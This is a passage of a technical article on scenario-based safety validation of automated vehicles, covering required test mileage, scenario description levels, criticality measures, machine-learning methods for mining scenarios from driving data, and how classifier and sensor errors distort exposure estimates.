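# Scenario-based safety validation of automated driving: using machine learning to generate and select test cases

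## Why automated vehicles are tested on scenarios

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver, within stated limits. Those limits are its operational design domain (ODD), which covers the roads, weather, speeds, traffic and other conditions its developers built it for. A driverless taxi's ODD might be the surface streets of one city, and a truck's might be a set of motorways in dry weather. Before a company removes the driver, it has to show, in a way that an authority can check, that the vehicle is safe enough throughout the ODD.

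Scenario-based safety validation is a common way to assess whether an automated driving system (ADS) is safe. Engineers use it because driving the vehicle long enough to measure its crash rate takes too many miles. They break traffic down into short, defined situations, such as another car cutting in, run the ADS through many versions of each, and use the results to estimate how it would perform in ordinary driving. They now use machine learning at almost every stage, from picking situations out of recorded traffic to estimating how often the vehicle would crash.

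### The miles a road test would need

Suppose that an ADS crashes at a constant average rate of r per mile, and that each crash is independent of the others. The number of crashes in n miles then follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−rn). A tester who has driven n miles without a crash wants to rule out a rate of r or higher. At the usual standard of 95% confidence, a vehicle with rate r must have had at most a 5% chance of producing such a clean record:

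e^(−rn) ≤ 0.05, and therefore n ≥ −ln(0.05)/r ≈ 3/r

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to deaths on American roads. It used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the required distance is 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover it. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, gives the latest rate as 1.10, which reduces the required distance to 272 million miles.

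The 95% means that an unsafe vehicle would fail the test at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that a vehicle that passes is safe enough, which would also depend on some prior belief about the vehicle. The formula appears in ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise when a system works as built but its sensing or judgement falls short. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) set out its assumptions in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*: events occur independently and at a constant rate, and the test route sufficiently covers the situations the vehicle will meet. The tester must also fix the plan in advance, including how many deaths it allows. A plan that allows one death instead of none needs about 435 million miles at the 2016 rate. A tester who sees a death near the end of a zero-death test cannot extend the test to allow for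 it, because that would raise the chance of passing an unsafe vehicle above 5%.

The required distance is shortest when no deaths occur. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to measure a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%. If an ADS really is 20% better than human drivers, the fleet would have to drive more than 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it. Less serious events are far easier to count because they are more common. Driving 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the vehicle does no worse than the human rate of reported injuries.

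By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost the distance in the 2016 calculation. It reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a statistically significant difference. It reports no separate result for deaths, because the miles are still too few. The miles were also driven after the service opened to the public, so they could not have informed the decision to open it, and they combine many software releases.

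Pooling miles across software versions matters because a crash-free record is evidence about the version that was driving. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the testing behind a reliability claim to come from the same software version. An update may raise or lower the crash rate, and the old miles alone cannot show which. If a developer released new software every four weeks, the fleet of 100 cars would cover about 1.7 million miles per version, or about 0.6% of the required distance. Finishing the test within four weeks would take more than 16,000 cars. Betschinske and colleagues describe a procedure in which a serious failure during the test also obliges the developer to modify the system and start again.

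*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) accepts, as a first approximation, that the rate stays constant through small updates, for example where a simple safety subsystem catches most of the learned software's errors. It does not extend this to a thoroughly retrained component or a move to another country. The paper also shows that strong prior evidence of safety can reduce the miles needed. That evidence has to come from outside the road test, and for an ADS much of it comes from simulation.

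### From a description to a test case

A scenario is a short sequence of traffic events around the tested vehicle. *Survey on Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (Riedmaier, Ponn and colleagues, 2020) gives a typical length of around ten seconds. Almost nothing happens during most of a long motorway journey, and scenarios let testers run only the eventful seconds.

The survey also covers alternatives to scenario-based testing. In "shadow mode", new software runs passively in ordinary cars and engineers study what it would have done. However, surrounding drivers respond to the car's actual movements, so the recording cannot show what would have happened if the software had acted differently. Formal verification, a mathematical proof of safe behaviour across the whole ODD, would be stronger than any set of tests, but it does not yet scale to systems this complex. A developer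 can also start with a very small ODD, such as one stretch of road in good visibility with a safety driver, and enlarge it in steps. This suits a local taxi service better than a vehicle meant to drive anywhere.

Engineers describe scenarios at three levels of detail, which *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) named functional, logical and concrete. The paper uses three levels so that people can discuss hazards in words and still give a test rig the numbers it requires.

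At the functional level, the cut-in is described in a sentence: "On a motorway, a slower car moves from the neighbouring lane into the lane ahead of the tested vehicle." Experts can discuss this description, but it is not specific enough to run as a test.

The logical level replaces the words with parameters and ranges. The gap when the car enters the lane might run from 5 to 60 m, the closing speed from 0 to 15 m/s and the tested vehicle's speed from 20 to 35 m/s. A logical scenario can also include probability distributions for these values and the correlations between them. Both are optional in the definition, but an estimate of the crash rate depends on them.

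At the concrete level, every parameter has one value. For example, the tested vehicle travels at 30 m/s and the other car enters the lane 20 m ahead at 22 m/s, so the closing speed is 8 m/s. Such a scenario is a test case because it can be run. The tester also needs a pass/fail criterion, such as "no contact", to judge the result, and *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) includes this criterion in its definition of a test case.

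The phrase "every parameter" is somewhat ambiguous. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes concrete scenarios that fix attributes, such as the gap and the closing speed, from those that fix whole trajectories. In the cut-in, the attributes at the moment of entry do not determine whether the other driver then brakes. Two teams can therefore run a test case with the same attributes and get different results because the other car slows down in only one team's test.

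How dangerous is this cut-in? Engineers answer with a criticality measure, a number for how close a situation is to a crash. Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed:

20 m / 8 m/s = 2.5 s

Required braking is the constant deceleration that removes the closing speed just before the gap runs out, provided the other car holds its speed:

8² / (2 × 20) = 1.6 m/s²

That is gentle braking, but it is enough only if the vehicle brakes at once. If the ADS takes a second to recognise the cut-in, the gap shrinks to 12 m and the required deceleration rises to 2.7 m/s². After two seconds the gap is 4 m, and the vehicle can still avoid contact by braking hard at 8 m/s². This test case is therefore easy for an ADS that notices the other car promptly, but if the ADS takes longer than two seconds, the vehicle will crash.

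The two measures can rank cases differently. A car that enters 40 m ahead with a closing speed of 16 m/s also gives a time to collision of 2.5 s, but it requires braking at 3.2 m/s², twice as hard as in the earlier case. A tester who ranks cases by time to collision alone would treat the two as equal.

One logical scenario can produce too many concrete scenarios to test. Three parameters with ten values each make 1,000 test cases. A realistic description includes the road layout, signs and markings, roadworks, other road users and the weather, and ten parameters with ten values each already make ten billion cases. At ten seconds each, that is over 3,000 years of simulated driving. Testers therefore need methods for choosing cases, and a standing doubt about scenario testing is whether the chosen cases represent the ones left out. Riedmaier and colleagues point out that a small fixed set would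 not work, because developers would tune their vehicles to it.

### Simulation, test track and road

Test cases can run in three places. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes them as the testing pillars of a method that a United Nations working party on vehicle rules is developing. The method also includes an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring after release.

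Simulation is fast and cannot injure anyone, so most test cases run there. The results are only as accurate as the models of the sensors, the vehicle and the other road users. A test track uses the real vehicle with dummy cars and pedestrians. Testers can repeat the 20 m cut-in there under controlled conditions, but only a limited number of times. On the public road everything is real, including the behaviour of other drivers, but testers have to wait for a cut-in to happen and cannot set the gap.

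In practice they support one another. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo runs each candidate software release through a set of concrete scenarios in simulation, scores each run for collision and serious injury, and compares the total with its acceptance criteria. Before it starts driverless service in a new ODD, Waymo also compares simulated results with test-track results from the same software. Rerunning a scenario set partly solves the problem of software changes, because a company cannot repeat 275 million miles of driving for every release.

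### Can it fail, and how often will it fail?

A tester can put two different questions to an ADS, and much confusion in this field comes from answering one with evidence for the other. "Can it fail?" asks for an example: a test case in which the vehicle crashes, so that engineers can repair the cause. "How often will it fail?" asks for a rate in ordinary driving. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, connect this to an old division in software engineering between testing to find faults and testing to decide whether a product is fit for release. They define the probability of failure in a randomly chosen scenario, which in slightly simplified notation is

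P(failure) = ∫ I(x) p(x) dx

Here x is a test case, I(x) is 1 if the vehicle fails in it and 0 if it does not, and p(x) describes how likely ordinary driving within the ODD is to produce it. Searching for failures only requires finding some x for which I(x) = 1, while estimating the failure rate also requires p(x). If a search algorithm runs 1,000 cut-ins and the vehicle crashes in 400, the 40% reflects how well the algorithm finds failures and gives almost no information about the crash rate on the road.

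The difference affects which faults get repaired. Suppose a vehicle has two faults. The first causes a crash in half of all extreme cut-ins, which occur once in 50 million miles, so it causes one crash per 100 million miles. The second causes a crash in one in twenty milder cut-ins, which occur once in a million miles, so it causes five crashes over the same distance. A search for the scenario most likely to cause a crash would find the first fault, but repairing the second would prevent five times as many crashes. The 2025 paper cites a similar case in conventional software, a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation.

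Zhao and colleagues find that neither ordinary driving nor scenario testing is the better test in all conditions. Ordinary driving tends to expose the faults that matter most in use, but it does so very slowly at the failure rates Kalra and Paddock considered. Scenario tests can also be used to estimate a failure rate if the tester knows how often each scenario occurs and accounts for this in the calculation.

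The work therefore follows a fairly settled order. Engineers collect naturalistic driving data, which are recordings of ordinary traffic, and check them for errors. They extract scenarios and count how often each occurs per mile or hour, which is its exposure. Learned traffic models, which give the probability of what other road users do next, generate scenarios that the recordings lack. Engineers use search algorithms to find test cases in which the vehicle fails, and selection methods to choose which other cases to run. They then estimate the crash rate, often by importance sampling, which tests dangerous cases more often than they occur and weights the results to correct for this. They check the simulator against the real vehicle and the tests against the ODD. Coverage of the ODD also concerns regulators under UN Regulation No. 185. Engineers present the evidence in a safety case, a structured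 argument that the ADS is free of unreasonable risk. Errors in the early steps carry through to the later ones. If the recordings miss half of the hard cut-ins, the measured exposure of hard cut-ins will be half its true value, and so will their contribution to the estimated crash rate, no matter how many simulations engineers run.

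## Finding and classifying scenarios in recorded driving

Naturalistic driving data consist of video, laser scans and position logs, without labels showing where a cut-in begins. Engineers have to turn these data into a scenario library, in which each entry has a type, a set of parameters and a link back to the recording. They also have to record how much driving they searched so that they can calculate exposure. *Categorizing Data-Driven Methods for Test Scenario Generation to Assess Automated Driving Systems* (2024), a survey of 64 studies, found that researchers often leave the operational design domain (ODD) undefined. Without a defined ODD, engineers can collect thousands of cut-ins and still not know how common they are where the vehicle will drive.

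### From raw recording to library entry

The first step is tracking. A detector draws a box around each road user in each frame, and a tracker links the boxes over time. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (Ramdhan, Dagenais and colleagues, 2026) uses a common pair of methods, a Kalman filter to predict where each box should appear next and the Hungarian algorithm to find the best overall match between predictions and new detections. If the tracker loses a car behind a truck during a cut-in and then gives it a new identity, the data contain two cars, neither of which made a complete cut-in. The team found that such broken tracks were a common cause of missed scenarios.

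Next, engineers place the tracks on a map, since a cut-in is a change of lane. Without a map, the open-source tool that Ramdhan and colleagues started from treats every road as having three lanes, with the recording vehicle always in the middle. They measured the effect on 850 recordings of 15 seconds from Argoverse 2, a public dataset of American city driving. For cut-ins from the right, camera tracking alone gave a precision (the share of reported cut-ins that are real) of 39% and a recall (the share of real cut-ins that are reported) of 28%. Adding accurate positions and speeds raised these figures to 85% and 78%. Adding the map then raised precision to 94% and left recall unchanged. Results on raw data would probably be worse, because the accurate positions came from the dataset's annotations, and the team identified the 64 reference cut-ins by applying rules to those same annotations.

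The third step is to cut the recording into segments. Fixed-length pieces are simple, but a boundary can fall in the middle of a manoeuvre. In *Behavior-Centric Extraction of Scenarios from Highway Traffic Data*, Roßberg, Hasirlioglu and colleagues (2026) instead extract a segment around each change in a vehicle's behaviour, from two seconds before the change to three seconds after it. A change can be a lane change or a sustained change in acceleration, for example more than 0.2 m/s² for four seconds or 0.4 m/s² for one second. The segments line up in time, although the fixed window can still cut off a long manoeuvre. Because they treat each car in turn as the vehicle of interest, they detect a cut-in even if the driver behind does not react, but in that case they record it only as a lane change by the car that cut in.

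After labelling the segment, engineers extract its parameters, such as the gap and closing speed at the moment of entry, and fit distributions to them across the library. These values depend on how "entry" is defined. Ramdhan and colleagues assign a vehicle to the lane that contains the centre of its box. Suppose a car 1.8 m wide moves sideways at 1 m/s, and its edge touches the lane line when the gap is 20 m and the closing speed is 8 m/s. Its centre crosses the line 0.9 seconds later, when the gap is 12.8 m. The time to collision is 2.5 s if entry begins when the edge touches the line, but 1.6 s if it begins when the centre crosses, so two libraries with different definitions cannot share a fitted distribution.

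### Four ways to label a segment

| Method | Inputs | Human labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | Tracks, usually a map | None to run, a sample to check the thresholds |
| Supervised classifier | Tracks as time series, such as lateral distance | Examples of every type |
| Clustering | Tracks of all vehicles in the segment | None to run, but someone has to interpret the clusters |
| Text query | Tracks, a map and often camera images | None to run, a labelled set to measure accuracy |

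**Hand-written rules** describe a scenario as a sequence of conditions. For a cut-in from the right, Ramdhan and colleagues require a car to be in the adjacent right lane heading the same way, then partly in the recording vehicle's lane in front of it, and then directly ahead within a set distance. A program checks each track against the sequence. When the program misclassifies a track, an engineer can see which condition failed and why.

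Rules are a strong baseline. Roßberg and colleagues marked 119 behaviour changes by hand in the tracks of 100 vehicles from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. Their rules found 109 of them and raised 38 false alarms, for a recall of 92% and a precision of 74%. A learned method, which declared a change whenever a vehicle's motion moved from one cluster to another, had a recall of 72% and a precision of 30%. But motorway driving suits rules because there are few kinds of manoeuvre and the lanes are clear. Thresholds that work there may fail elsewhere, and they also affect which traffic is counted. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) applies a rule-based detector to recordings from Waymo's vehicles, but only those in which the vehicle kept above 5 m/s for at least five seconds. This is reasonable for studying gaps, but an exposure figure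 from the same data would leave out cut-ins in slow queues.

**Supervised classifiers** learn from labelled examples to tell scenario types apart. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses one in the second of two labelling stages, to refine and check the labels from the first. The classifier is a time-series forest, a set of decision trees that vote on how to classify a signal by its shape. The signal here is the lateral distance to the other car. The classifier distinguishes cut-ins, cut-outs and cut-throughs (a car crossing several lanes in one movement) on each side. The data first need correcting for road curvature, because a car following a bend can look as if it is changing lane.

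More complex networks do not necessarily label better. Roßberg and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison of methods for extracting manoeuvres in which simple rules were competitive with learned models. Much of the research also addresses a different task. *Prediction of Lane Change Intentions of Human Drivers* (2025) trains three kinds of neural network on highD to recognise a lane change before it happens, whereas someone building a library can also use the recording of what happened next.

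The labels limit how well a classifier can score. Some teams generate them with rules, and a classifier trained on them is likely to learn the rules' mistakes. People also disagree about how to label clips. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) sorted clips of drivers taking over from assistance systems, separating ordinary lane keeping and car following from turns, lane changes and stops. When the team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the first labels, the two sets agreed on 79.4%. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.53, because chance alone would have produced about 56% agreement. If both sets contain independent errors at the same rate, about 12% of the labels in each are wrong, and a perfect classifier would appear to be 88% accurate.

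**Clustering** needs no labels. A network called an autoencoder compresses each segment into a short list of numbers from which it can rebuild the original, and an algorithm groups segments whose numbers are close together. To rebuild a segment, the network must reproduce every car in it, so irrelevant cars can affect the grouping. Roßberg and colleagues tested this by adding a distant car, with no influence on the manoeuvre, to 50 lane-change segments. Only 6.8% of the altered segments stayed in the same cluster as their originals. The share rose to 56.8% when the team also trained the network to predict the manoeuvre type and how strongly each neighbour affected the vehicle. Both training signals came from hand-written formulas, so the improvement came from reintroducing expert rules. Even then, adding an irrelevant car moved over 40% of the segments to a different cluster, so the number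 of segments in a cluster is a poor measure of exposure.

Clustering is more useful for sorting segments whose type is already known. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) divides about 177,000 road-test segments of cut-ins into 27 groups. Searching the same representation for similar segments groups slow cut-ins at close range, and separately groups fast cut-ins at long range with other vehicles in between. An engineer can use such groups to check whether a test set underrepresents one kind of cut-in.

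**Text queries** let an engineer search for a scenario nobody defined in advance, such as a cyclist passing between a bus and a construction barrier. *RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2025) introduced the main benchmark for this, with 10,000 queries on 1,000 Argoverse 2 recordings. A system has to decide whether the described event occurs, when, and which road users take part. The paper's own method, RefProg, essentially automates rule writing. A large language model writes a short program from ready-made functions such as "turning" or "in same lane", and the program is then run on the tracks.

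The main score, HOTA-Temporal, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well a method finds the right road users, keeps their identities consistent and gets the times right. RefProg scored 50.1. Returning every road user of the right class scored 19.2, and matching images of each road user to the text scored 17.2, partly because a single image does not show motion. Perfect tracks would have raised RefProg's score to 64.8, which is less than a third of the way from 50.1 to 100. In the final version of the paper, Davidson and colleagues (2026) also gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the track files without the ready-made functions, and it scored 37.2.

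The benchmark probably favours programs of this kind because a language model composed most of the reference scenarios from a similar set of functions. People then spent 200 hours checking and correcting the definitions against video. The 2025 version describes RefProg as too slow for real-world use, although it can run in parallel.

Several successors appeared in 2026. *Claude Code-Driving Scenario Mining for the Argoverse 2 Challenge* (Deng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reproduces that year's results, in which RefProg scored only 26.3. The benchmark's public competition therefore seems to have become harder, and scores from the two years are not comparable. The 2026 winner reached 38.5. The third-placed system, described in *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), repairs broken tracks, runs each program on real recordings and has the language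 model correct the program based on what it retrieved. Its largest gain, 7.4 points on the validation set, came from better functions. Some of these average the evidence over several frames, and others use a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to identify things that tracks do not contain, such as the state of a traffic light. The system repairs familiar programming errors, such as a reversed relation, a threshold so strict that nothing passes, or the wrong class of road user.

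Deng and colleagues used a coding agent to write the programs and a vision-language model to reject results it could not confirm in the images. They scored 27.9, slightly above the baseline. Such a filter can remove false alarms but cannot recover missed scenarios. *SMc2f* (2026) also builds on RefAV and searches in stages, from coarse to fine. NVIDIA's *AV Causal Scenario Retrieval Challenge*, which closed to entries in November 2026, has about 2,000 queries on more than 600 videos, covering causes as well as events.

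These systems are useful for finding examples but not yet for counting them. In 2026, Cao and colleagues' system had the best balanced accuracy, 77%, for deciding whether the event was happening at a given moment. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity (the share of negatives that the method correctly leaves out). If both were 77%, a search for an event that fills 1% of the recording would return about 30 wrong moments for every right one.

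Ramdhan and colleagues combine the two approaches. They ask a vision-language model a narrow question about each recording, such as whether it is snowing, and store the answer. Fixed rules then use the stored answers to extract scenarios. Repeating the extraction on the same answers gives the same result each time, which matters if the library is to serve as evidence.

### Screening for criticality

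Most entries in a library are uneventful, so engineers look for the ones worth turning into demanding tests. They usually set a threshold on a criticality measure. Wang and Zhou flagged takeovers using nine such indicators, including a time to collision below 2 s in the following five seconds and braking harder than 5 m/s². They reviewed 749 cases by hand. In 43%, the vehicle was closing rapidly on the one ahead, and in 11%, another vehicle suddenly cut in.

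Their data also show how thresholds go wrong. In 13% of the reviewed cases, the log omitted the vehicle visible ahead, recorded it late or did not match it, so a time to collision computed from the log was unreliable. Among 2,031 takeovers in which the vehicle was closing on the one ahead, 78.5% had a lower minimum time to collision in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before, so a screen that stopped at the takeover would have missed the worst moment in most of them. Four of the nine thresholds were percentiles, set to pick out the most extreme 2% of cases. Such thresholds flag 2% of cases however calm the traffic, so the number flagged does not measure danger.

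*ScenarioCharacterization* (Navarro, Duan and colleagues, 2026) provides an open-source toolkit that computes criticality scores in a common format for several public datasets, which makes the datasets easier to compare. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models* (2026) instead trains a model to predict normal traffic and flags the segments it predicts badly. This avoids fixed thresholds and labels, but it may also flag unusual driving that is safe, such as a car reversing slowly into a driveway.

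*Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines physical risk with risk as drivers perceive it. It models perceived risk as a "driver risk field" in front of the vehicle that weakens with distance, reaches further ahead at higher speeds and widens when the driver steers. Physical risk grows with the other vehicle's kinetic energy and with the relative speed. Multiplying the two gives a risk score that is high when another road user is inside the field and likely to cause serious harm. Computing this score for every frame of a large dataset is slow, so the team trained a neural network to predict it from a short stretch of past motion.

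They trained the network on one dataset and tested it on another, FLUID, which covers busy intersections with traffic lights and has risk labels. Given a random hazardous segment and a random safe one, the network ranked the hazardous one higher 79% of the time, compared with 73% for PODAR, an earlier collision-risk model, and 68% for time headway (the time gap to the vehicle in front). Two other standard measures, including one based on required braking, did no better than chance. Of the 1,000 segments the network ranked highest, 80% were hazardous. Of its top 100, 95% were hazardous, slightly below the 98% for time headway.

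About 60% of the segments in FLUID were probably hazardous, an unusually high share for testing a screen. A random ranking has an average precision roughly equal to the share of hazardous segments, and one of the measures that ranked no better than chance had an average precision of 0.60. Picking segments at random would then have been right about 60% of the time. If the network separated hazardous segments from the rest equally well in traffic where 1% are hazardous, the same cut-off would give a precision of about 3%. The perceived part of the score is a formula rather than a set of drivers' ratings, and the team did not test the score without it, so the study does not show how much that part contributes.

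### How classifier errors distort exposure

Even a classifier with very high specificity is unreliable for counting rare events. When Ramdhan and colleagues searched for school buses with their stop signs extended, their system found all seven recordings that contained one and rejected 99.2% of the others. It also flagged seven recordings by mistake, so half of its results were wrong.

The same thing happens with cut-ins. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 clips contain a cut-in, and that a classifier has 95% recall and 98% specificity:

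Correct detections: 0.95 × 1,000 = 950

False alarms: 0.02 × 99,000 = 1,980

Clips labelled as cut-ins: 950 + 1,980 = 2,930

Only 32% of the clips labelled as cut-ins are really cut-ins. If each clip lasts ten seconds, the recording covers 278 hours and the true exposure is 3.6 cut-ins per hour, but counting every labelled clip would give 10.5 per hour.

If the error rates are known, the tester can correct the count. Let q be the share of clips that the classifier labels as cut-ins, and π the true share. Then

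q = recall × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

π = (q + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Here π = (0.0293 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0093 / 0.93 = 0.01, which recovers the 1,000 cut-ins.

The correction depends on error rates that may not hold in another city. Ramdhan and colleagues found that their system confused one vehicle with another especially often in dense traffic and on streets lined with parked cars. The table below shows a hypothetical example in which every city has 1,000 cut-ins in 100,000 clips, and the tester corrects each count with the error rates from city A.

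| City | Recall | Specificity | Clips labelled as cut-ins | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 98% | 2,930 | 1,000 |
| B | 85% | 98% | 2,830 | 892 |
| C | 95% | 97% | 3,920 | 2,065 |
| D | 95% | 99% | 1,940 | −65 |

A ten-point fall in recall lowers the estimated number of cut-ins by 11%. A one-point fall in specificity doubles it, and a one-point rise makes it negative. A tester can tell from a negative estimate that something is wrong, but the estimate for city C looks plausible.

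Measuring specificity again in each city would mean checking about 85,000 clips without cut-ins, most of the recording, to keep its contribution to the error within 10% of the true count at 95% confidence. Reviewing every clip that the classifier labels as a cut-in takes much less work, about 24 hours for 2,930 clips at 30 seconds each. The reviewers confirm 950, and dividing by the 95% recall gives 1,000. Specificity no longer affects the estimate, so city C also comes out at 1,000, although its reviewers have more clips to watch. City B comes out at 895 because the estimate still depends on recall. Recall is harder to check by hand because the 50 missed cut-ins in city A are spread among 97,070 unlabelled clips, or about one in 1,900. Reviewers can look first at clips the classifier only narrowly rejected, but they also need a random sample of the rest in case the classifier misses some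 kinds of cut-in entirely.

False alarms also affect the fitted parameters. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 real cut-ins are hard ones, with a very short gap, and that none of the false alarms look like this. The classifier finds 47.5 of the hard ones on average, which is 1.6% of the 2,930 labelled clips instead of the true 5%. Multiplying the raw count by the raw share gives 47.5, close to the true 50, because the two errors nearly cancel. But if the tester corrects the count to 1,000 and keeps the distribution fitted to all 2,930 clips, the estimate falls to 16 hard cut-ins. The estimated exposure to the most dangerous cases is then about a third of its true value.

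## Checking the driving data

Even a perfect classifier would reproduce every fault in the recordings. It could not correct a sensor error that places a car two metres from its true position, or make up for a fleet that never drove at night. Engineers therefore need to know what each data source records well and how large its errors are before they fit distributions to it.

### What each source records

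| Source | Records well | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Drone video | Nearly every vehicle in view, since traffic does not block the camera | Night, heavy rain and strong wind, anything under trees or bridges |
| Vehicle fleet | Many roads, at most hours and in most weather | Pedestrians hidden behind parked cars, roads the fleet does not use |
| Roadside sensors | One place for months at a time | Vehicles hidden behind trucks, every other road layout |
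| Police crash records | Real crashes, with injuries, road type and weather | Minor crashes, near misses, exact movements before impact |
| Insurance claims | Minor damage that drivers never report to the police | Damage nobody claims for, movements before impact |

None of these sources records what a driver intended. When a car drifts towards a lane line, its driver may be about to change lane or may be looking at a phone, and may react differently to the vehicle alongside in each case.

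Drones give the clearest view of traffic but only of a short stretch of road. Zhu, Chang and colleagues (2026) filmed 140 m of a Texas highway for *A Systematic Evaluation of Infrastructure-Based Radar System for Highway Traffic Monitoring*. At the average free-flow speed of 95 km/h, a car crosses that stretch in about five seconds, half the length of a typical scenario. Fleet vehicles record traffic for longer, but other drivers may react to them.

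Because data sources have different gaps, engineers can combine them. *Categorizing Data-Driven Methods for Test Scenario Generation to Assess Automated Driving Systems* found that real driving and police crash records are the most common inputs, and proposed a separate step, "scenario fusion", for merging scenarios from different sources. For example, crash records might show that a certain kind of cut-in often injures people, while drone video supplies the vehicles' speeds and the distances between them.

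### Position and speed error

Every criticality measure is calculated from positions and speeds, and both contain errors. *Advanced computer vision for extracting georeferenced vehicle trajectories from drone imagery* (Fonod, Cho and colleagues, 2024) compares drone tracks from Songdo, South Korea, with positions from a precise satellite receiver in an automated car. Over 15 passes through nine intersections, the mean deviation ranged from 0.24 m to 1.88 m and was below 1 m at seven of the intersections. However, the two clocks were not synchronised, so the team measured only the sideways distance between the receiver's position and the drone's track. A track running a metre ahead of the real car would have shown no deviation, even though an error in that direction would change the measured gap in a cut-in.

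Shadows also made the car look longer. Its true length is 4.64 m, and the mean estimate was 4.93 m. If the same thing happened to both cars in a cut-in, the measured gap between their bumpers would consistently be about 0.3 m too short.

Roadside radar can be much worse. Zhu and colleagues compared 80 minutes of data from a commercial radar with their drone video. The radar detected only 57% of the vehicles in an average frame, with 65% in free-flowing traffic, 54% in congestion and 33% at long range. Trucks hid some cars, and the radar split some trucks into several vehicles. For the vehicles it did detect, the mean position error was 1.79 m. This understates the radar's error, because a detection had to overlap the vehicle's bounding box in the drone data to count as a match, so the largest errors were counted as missed vehicles.

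Comparing the total number of tracks would not have revealed the problem. The radar produced 5,430 tracks and the drone 5,278, a difference of only 3%, because broken tracks offset missed vehicles in the count. The radar did measure average traffic speed to within 4%. Radar obtains speed directly from the change in frequency of the reflected wave, whereas a camera system calculates it from successive positions. If each position has an independent error of 0.1 m and the frames are 0.1 s apart, the calculated speed has an error of about 1.4 m/s. Smoothing reduces this error but can also make hard braking appear gentler than it was.

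Researchers used NGSIM, an older set of vehicle tracks from cameras above American roads, for years before discovering its errors. It had become the standard source for studying how drivers follow one another. Coifman and Li (2017) concluded in *A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset* that cleaning the published tracks could not correct the errors. Coifman also reports that re-extracting the tracks manually revealed mistakes in the original's scale and added 23% more vehicles.

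An error of 1 m in the gap and 1 m/s in the closing speed is therefore realistic for some recordings. In the earlier cut-in, the gap was 20 m, the closing speed 8 m/s and the required braking 1.6 m/s². With these errors, the required braking could come out anywhere between

(8 − 1)² / (2 × 21) = 1.2 m/s²

and

(8 + 1)² / (2 × 19) = 2.1 m/s²

The time to collision would be between 2.1 s and 3.0 s. If a scenario library sets the boundary between low and medium risk at 2 m/s², the same cut-in could fall on either side. Most of the spread comes from speed, which the formula squares. The speed error alone gives 1.2 to 2.0 m/s², compared with 1.5 to 1.7 m/s² for the gap error alone.

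Measurement errors inflate the count of dangerous cut-ins, because mild cut-ins are far more common than hard ones and so errors push more cases up across a threshold than down. Suppose required braking follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.5 m/s², and measurement error is normal with a standard deviation of 0.4 m/s². Of 100,000 cut-ins, 248 truly require more than 3 m/s², but about 341 will appear to in the recordings. Only 196 of those 341 truly exceed the threshold, and the other 52 hard cut-ins appear milder than they were. Recording ten times as many cut-ins would give about 3,410 instead of 2,480, which is the same 38% overestimate.

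Tracking errors can make recorded traffic look more dangerous than it was. In *How Good Are Deep Learning Methods for Automated Road Safety Analysis*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2025) ran three camera-based tracking methods on KITTI, a set of recordings from a moving car with hand-checked positions. All three methods reported too many interactions between road users and times to collision that were too short. The researchers identified two possible causes. A tracker can join two different road users into one track, and small errors in a parked car's position can make it appear to move. Stationary road users are common in such data, and make up 53.6% of the road users in Waymo's dataset according to *trajdata* (2023).

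In *Calculation of Error Rates for Detection of Critical Situations in Road Traffic*, Leich, Kendziorra and colleagues (2016) calculated the error rates of roadside cameras that flagged situations with a low time to collision. False alarms outnumbered correct detections by about five to one in one experiment and four to one in another. Trackers have improved since then, but a library of "critical" scenarios from roadside video still needs a manual check.

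### Selection of places and times

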